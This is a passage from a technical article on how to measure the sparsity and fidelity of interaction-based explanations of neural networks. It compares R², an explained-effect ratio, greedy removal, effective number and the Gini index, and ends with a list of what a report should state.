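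Simple models do better on other networks. For a ResNet-18 that detects glasses, the error was 1.57 for Shapley values, 0.42 for the index with terms up to pairs and 0.045 with terms up to triples. A fitted pairwise model would have an error of at most 0.42. Converting these errors into R² values would require the variance of the outputs.

The S-shaped probability curve from an earlier section shows that a list of salient interactions can mislead without a baseline. Each of ten words added 1 to the log odds, and the probabilities gave 592 salient AND interactions. An additive model with 11 parameters predicts those probabilities with an R² of 0.96. The 592 salient interactions alone reach only 0.63, even with a constant that corrects the average error, because the 430 nonzero effects below the threshold are large when combined.

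How much the interactions improve on a simpler model also depends on the baseline. If an additive model reached 0.80 on the networks in the 2026 study, the 100 interactions would remove 98.5 percent of its error. If a pairwise model reached 0.996, they would remove only a quarter of its error, and the pairwise model would be the more attractive explanation because it is shorter. The main article reports neither baseline.

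### Errors close to the original input

R² weights every masked version equally, and most versions have about half their units masked. Of the 1,024 versions of a ten-word text, 672 have four to six words visible. Only 11 have at most one word masked, and these are usually the ones a user cares about.

Suppose each of ten words adds 1 to the output, but the output falls by 3 when all ten are visible. The output for the complete text is then 7. An explanation that leaves out the ten-word interaction predicts 10, which is 43 percent too high. But it is wrong on only one of the 1,024 versions of the text, so its R² is 0.996, almost the same as the published 0.997.

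A table of errors by the number of masked units would show where a short explanation fails. It would have only 11 rows for ten units, and it should always include the row for the complete input. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* plots the error for every masked sentence separately, which is even more detailed, but the plot uses all the interactions. The same plot with only the salient interactions would also show where a short explanation fails.

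Another test uses the explanation to choose which units to remove. Kang and colleagues search for the r units whose removal should change the output most according to the explanation, then mask them and measure the actual change as a fraction of the original output. When r is small, the masked input stays close to the original. *ProxySPEX* found units with over 20 percent more influence on the output than those chosen by additive methods. However, an explanation can score well by identifying influential units even if it gets the size of the change wrong.

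### Keeping the interactions that improve the fit

Ren, Li and colleagues proposed a ratio for how much a set of retained interactions explains. If Ω is the retained set and Δ is the output on the complete input minus the sum of the retained effects, including the constant for the fully masked input, the explained-effect ratio is

R_Ω = Σ |I(S)| / (Σ |I(S)| + |Δ|), with both sums over the sets in Ω.

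The ratio uses only the complete input, so it can reveal the kind of error that R² can miss. But Δ is a signed sum, so it doesn't reflect discarded effects that cancel on the complete input. If half of the 970 weak effects in the opening example were positive and half negative, the ratio would be 1, even though those effects could still change many masked outputs.

Strong effects that cancel each other can also inflate the ratio. Suppose the retained effects are 10 and −9.9 and the discarded ones add up to 1. The retained effects contribute 0.1 to a total change of 1.1, but the ratio is 19.9/20.9, or about 0.95.

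The same paper has a better way to choose which interactions to keep. The method starts with all the effects and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the smallest squared error over all masked inputs. It is called greedy removal because it makes the best immediate choice at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best final set.

The table compares greedy removal with keeping the strongest effects in "not very good". All predictions start from v(∅), without an extra constant.

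| Effects kept | R², strongest kept | R², greedy removal | Explained-effect ratio, strongest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Adding the third-strongest effect, the 0.8 for "very" and "good", makes the explanation worse. It improves the prediction for "very good" but worsens the one for "not very good", because the three-word effect of −0.6 that partly offsets it is still missing. The explained-effect ratio falls for the same reason.

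Greedy removal does better with three and four effects because it accounts for how many outputs each effect influences. An effect of k units is active in 2^(n − k) masked versions, so the effect of "not" influences four outputs here and the three-word effect only one. Greedy removal therefore discards the three-word effect before the slightly weaker effect of "not". With ten units, the difference is much larger, because a single-unit effect influences 512 outputs and the ten-unit effect only one. A greedy list therefore tends to contain fewer high-order interactions than a list of the strongest effects.

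Ren, Li and colleagues don't adjust the remaining effects after removing others, arguing that freely fitted numbers would lose their meaning as Harsanyi dividends. *ProxySPEX*, which uses Fourier coefficients, refits the retained coefficients when this improves predictions on held-out data. Refitting usually gives a shorter list for the same accuracy, but each number then depends on which others are in the list.

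### The smallest set that reaches a fixed fidelity

A researcher can instead fix the fidelity and report how many interactions are needed to reach it. In the example, two effects are enough under greedy removal for an R² of 0.90, four for 0.95 and five for 0.99. The required fidelity is as arbitrary as a salience threshold, but it is easier to interpret because it limits the error of the explanation rather than the size of each omitted effect.

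Ren, Li and colleagues used a version of this when they counted the fewest patterns that explained more than 70 percent of the effects. In "not very good", the strongest effect gives an explained-effect ratio of 63 percent and the first two give 96 percent, so the count would be two. They also found that networks with adversarial training, which teaches them to resist deliberately misleading inputs, needed fewer patterns than ordinary networks to reach the same ratio. This may well be a real difference in sparsity, but the possible cancellation in Δ makes it less certain than the same result with R² would be.

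*ProxySPEX* plots fidelity against the number of retained coefficients. About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full approximation, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images with 60 to 85 units. A plot like this is more useful than a single number because readers can choose their own level of accuracy. For the Shanghai group's networks, it would also show the fidelity when only the salient interactions are kept and when 100 are kept.

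### The effective number and the Gini index

Some measures of sparsity need neither a threshold nor a required fidelity. The effective number of interactions is

N_eff = (Σ |I(S)|)² / Σ I(S)².

If k effects are equally strong and all others are zero, this is k²/k = k. Weak effects add a little to it without counting as whole interactions. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) recommends this ratio for signals whose small coefficients are never exactly zero. (Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that most of its coefficients are negligible.)

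The ratio belongs to a family of measures that *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) derives from entropy. The family ranges from the plain count of nonzero coefficients to the total strength divided by the strongest coefficient. In *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prefer a measure between these two, the exponential of the Shannon entropy −Σ p ln p, where p is each coefficient's share of the total strength.

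The Gini index, familiar from studies of income inequality, measures how unequally strength is distributed among the effects. If we rank N effects from strongest to weakest and r̄ is their average rank weighted by strength, the index is 1 − (2r̄ − 1)/N. It is 0 if all effects are equally strong and 1 − k/N if k effects are equally strong and the rest are zero.

The table applies these measures to the three invented strength curves from the section on thresholds, each with 1,023 effects.

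| Strength curve | Count at 5% | Effective number | Entropy version | Total / strongest | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 30 | 20 | 27 | 10.5 | 0.980 |
| 1/k | 19 | 34 | 182 | 7.5 | 0.735 |
| With a gap | 20 | 15 | 17 | 9.1 | 0.987 |

The 1/k curve is the sparsest of the three under the 5 percent rule but the least sparse under the effective number, the entropy version and the Gini index, because those measures include its long tail. The entropy version is especially sensitive to the tail. Dividing the total by the strongest effect gives the 1/k curve the lowest value again.

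The effective number describes the shape of the strength curve, so it can't replace a measure of fidelity. An effective number of 20 doesn't mean that 20 interactions are enough. On the exponential curve, the 20 strongest hold 86 percent of the total strength, and the 30 above the usual threshold hold 95 percent. The effective number also doesn't account for signs, which determine whether the weak effects cancel.

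The effective number's main advantage is that it changes gradually. In the earlier example of one strong effect and forty effects of 0.4, lowering the strong effect from 10 to 6 raised the count from 1 to 41, but it raises the effective number only from 6.4 to 11.4. In the example at the start of this section, if the 53 salient effects are equally strong, the effective number is 154, which reflects the long tail of weaker effects that the count leaves out.

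### Which measures allow comparisons?

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) recommends the Gini index because it was the only measure compared that met all six of the paper's criteria. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) applies the same six criteria to a measure for networks. One criterion, Robin Hood, requires sparsity to fall when some strength moves from a strong coefficient to a weak one. Another, cloning, requires sparsity to stay the same when every coefficient is duplicated.

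Cloning is a poor criterion for explanations because an explanation with 60 equally strong interactions is twice as long as one with 30, even if the number of possible interactions has also doubled. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* concedes that the criterion is arguable for some applications. The Gini index also rises when a researcher adds words that have no influence. With 30 equally strong interactions, the index is 0.88 for eight words and 0.97 for ten, while the effective number stays at 30.

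| Measure | All outputs double | Many weak effects | Word without influence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count at 5% of the strongest | same | left out | same |
| Count at a fixed threshold | may rise | left out | same |
| R² of a given set | same | included if they change outputs | same |
| Explained-effect ratio | same | included unless they cancel | same |
| Smallest set for a fixed R² | same | included if they change outputs | same |
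| Effective number | same | included, with little weight | same |
| Gini index | same | included, with more weight | rises |

The last column covers only the simplest difference in n. None of these measures makes words comparable with tokens or image patches, because changing the units changes the effects. The meaning of R² also depends on n, since the complete input is one of 1,024 versions when there are ten units but one of 65,536 when there are sixteen.

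The size of the smallest set of interactions that reaches a fixed R² seems the best single replacement for the count, as long as the error on the complete input is also reported. It measures how many interactions a person needs to read, which is what the count was meant to measure. The effective number is a useful addition because it is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Two networks can also be compared without a threshold. For each set of units, Ren, Li and colleagues took the smaller and the larger of the two networks' absolute effects, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. An interaction just above the threshold in one network and just below it in the other lowers the overlap between two lists of salient interactions, but it counts as a partial match under this measure. The outputs need a common scale first, since two otherwise identical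 networks would score 0.5 if one had outputs twice as large.

### What a report should state

For someone else to reproduce an interaction count, a report should give:

- the input units, their number, the rule for choosing them, and whether the rest of the input stayed visible
- the masking values and the output scale, including which token or class the output refers to
- the type of interaction, and for AND-OR interactions the loss, the starting values, the number of repeated runs and the treatment of duplicate single-unit effects
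- the noise allowance and what it is a percentage of
- the threshold, what it is a percentage of, and whether the empty set could affect it
- the number of inputs, any rule for excluding some of them, and the median and spread of the counts as well as the mean
- the number of salient interactions at each order, and the count at two or more thresholds
- the R² of the salient interactions alone, with and without an added constant, next to the R² of fitted additive and pairwise models
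- the error on the complete input, and whether the R² is an average over inputs or a pooled value.

The usual threshold is a percentage of the strongest interaction, while the noise allowance is a percentage of an output change, so the two percentages can't be compared directly.

Researchers could also publish the network's outputs on the masked inputs. For 1,000 inputs with ten units each, this is about a million numbers, or 4 megabytes. Anyone could then recalculate the counts with another threshold, another type of interaction or larger units, without access to the network.
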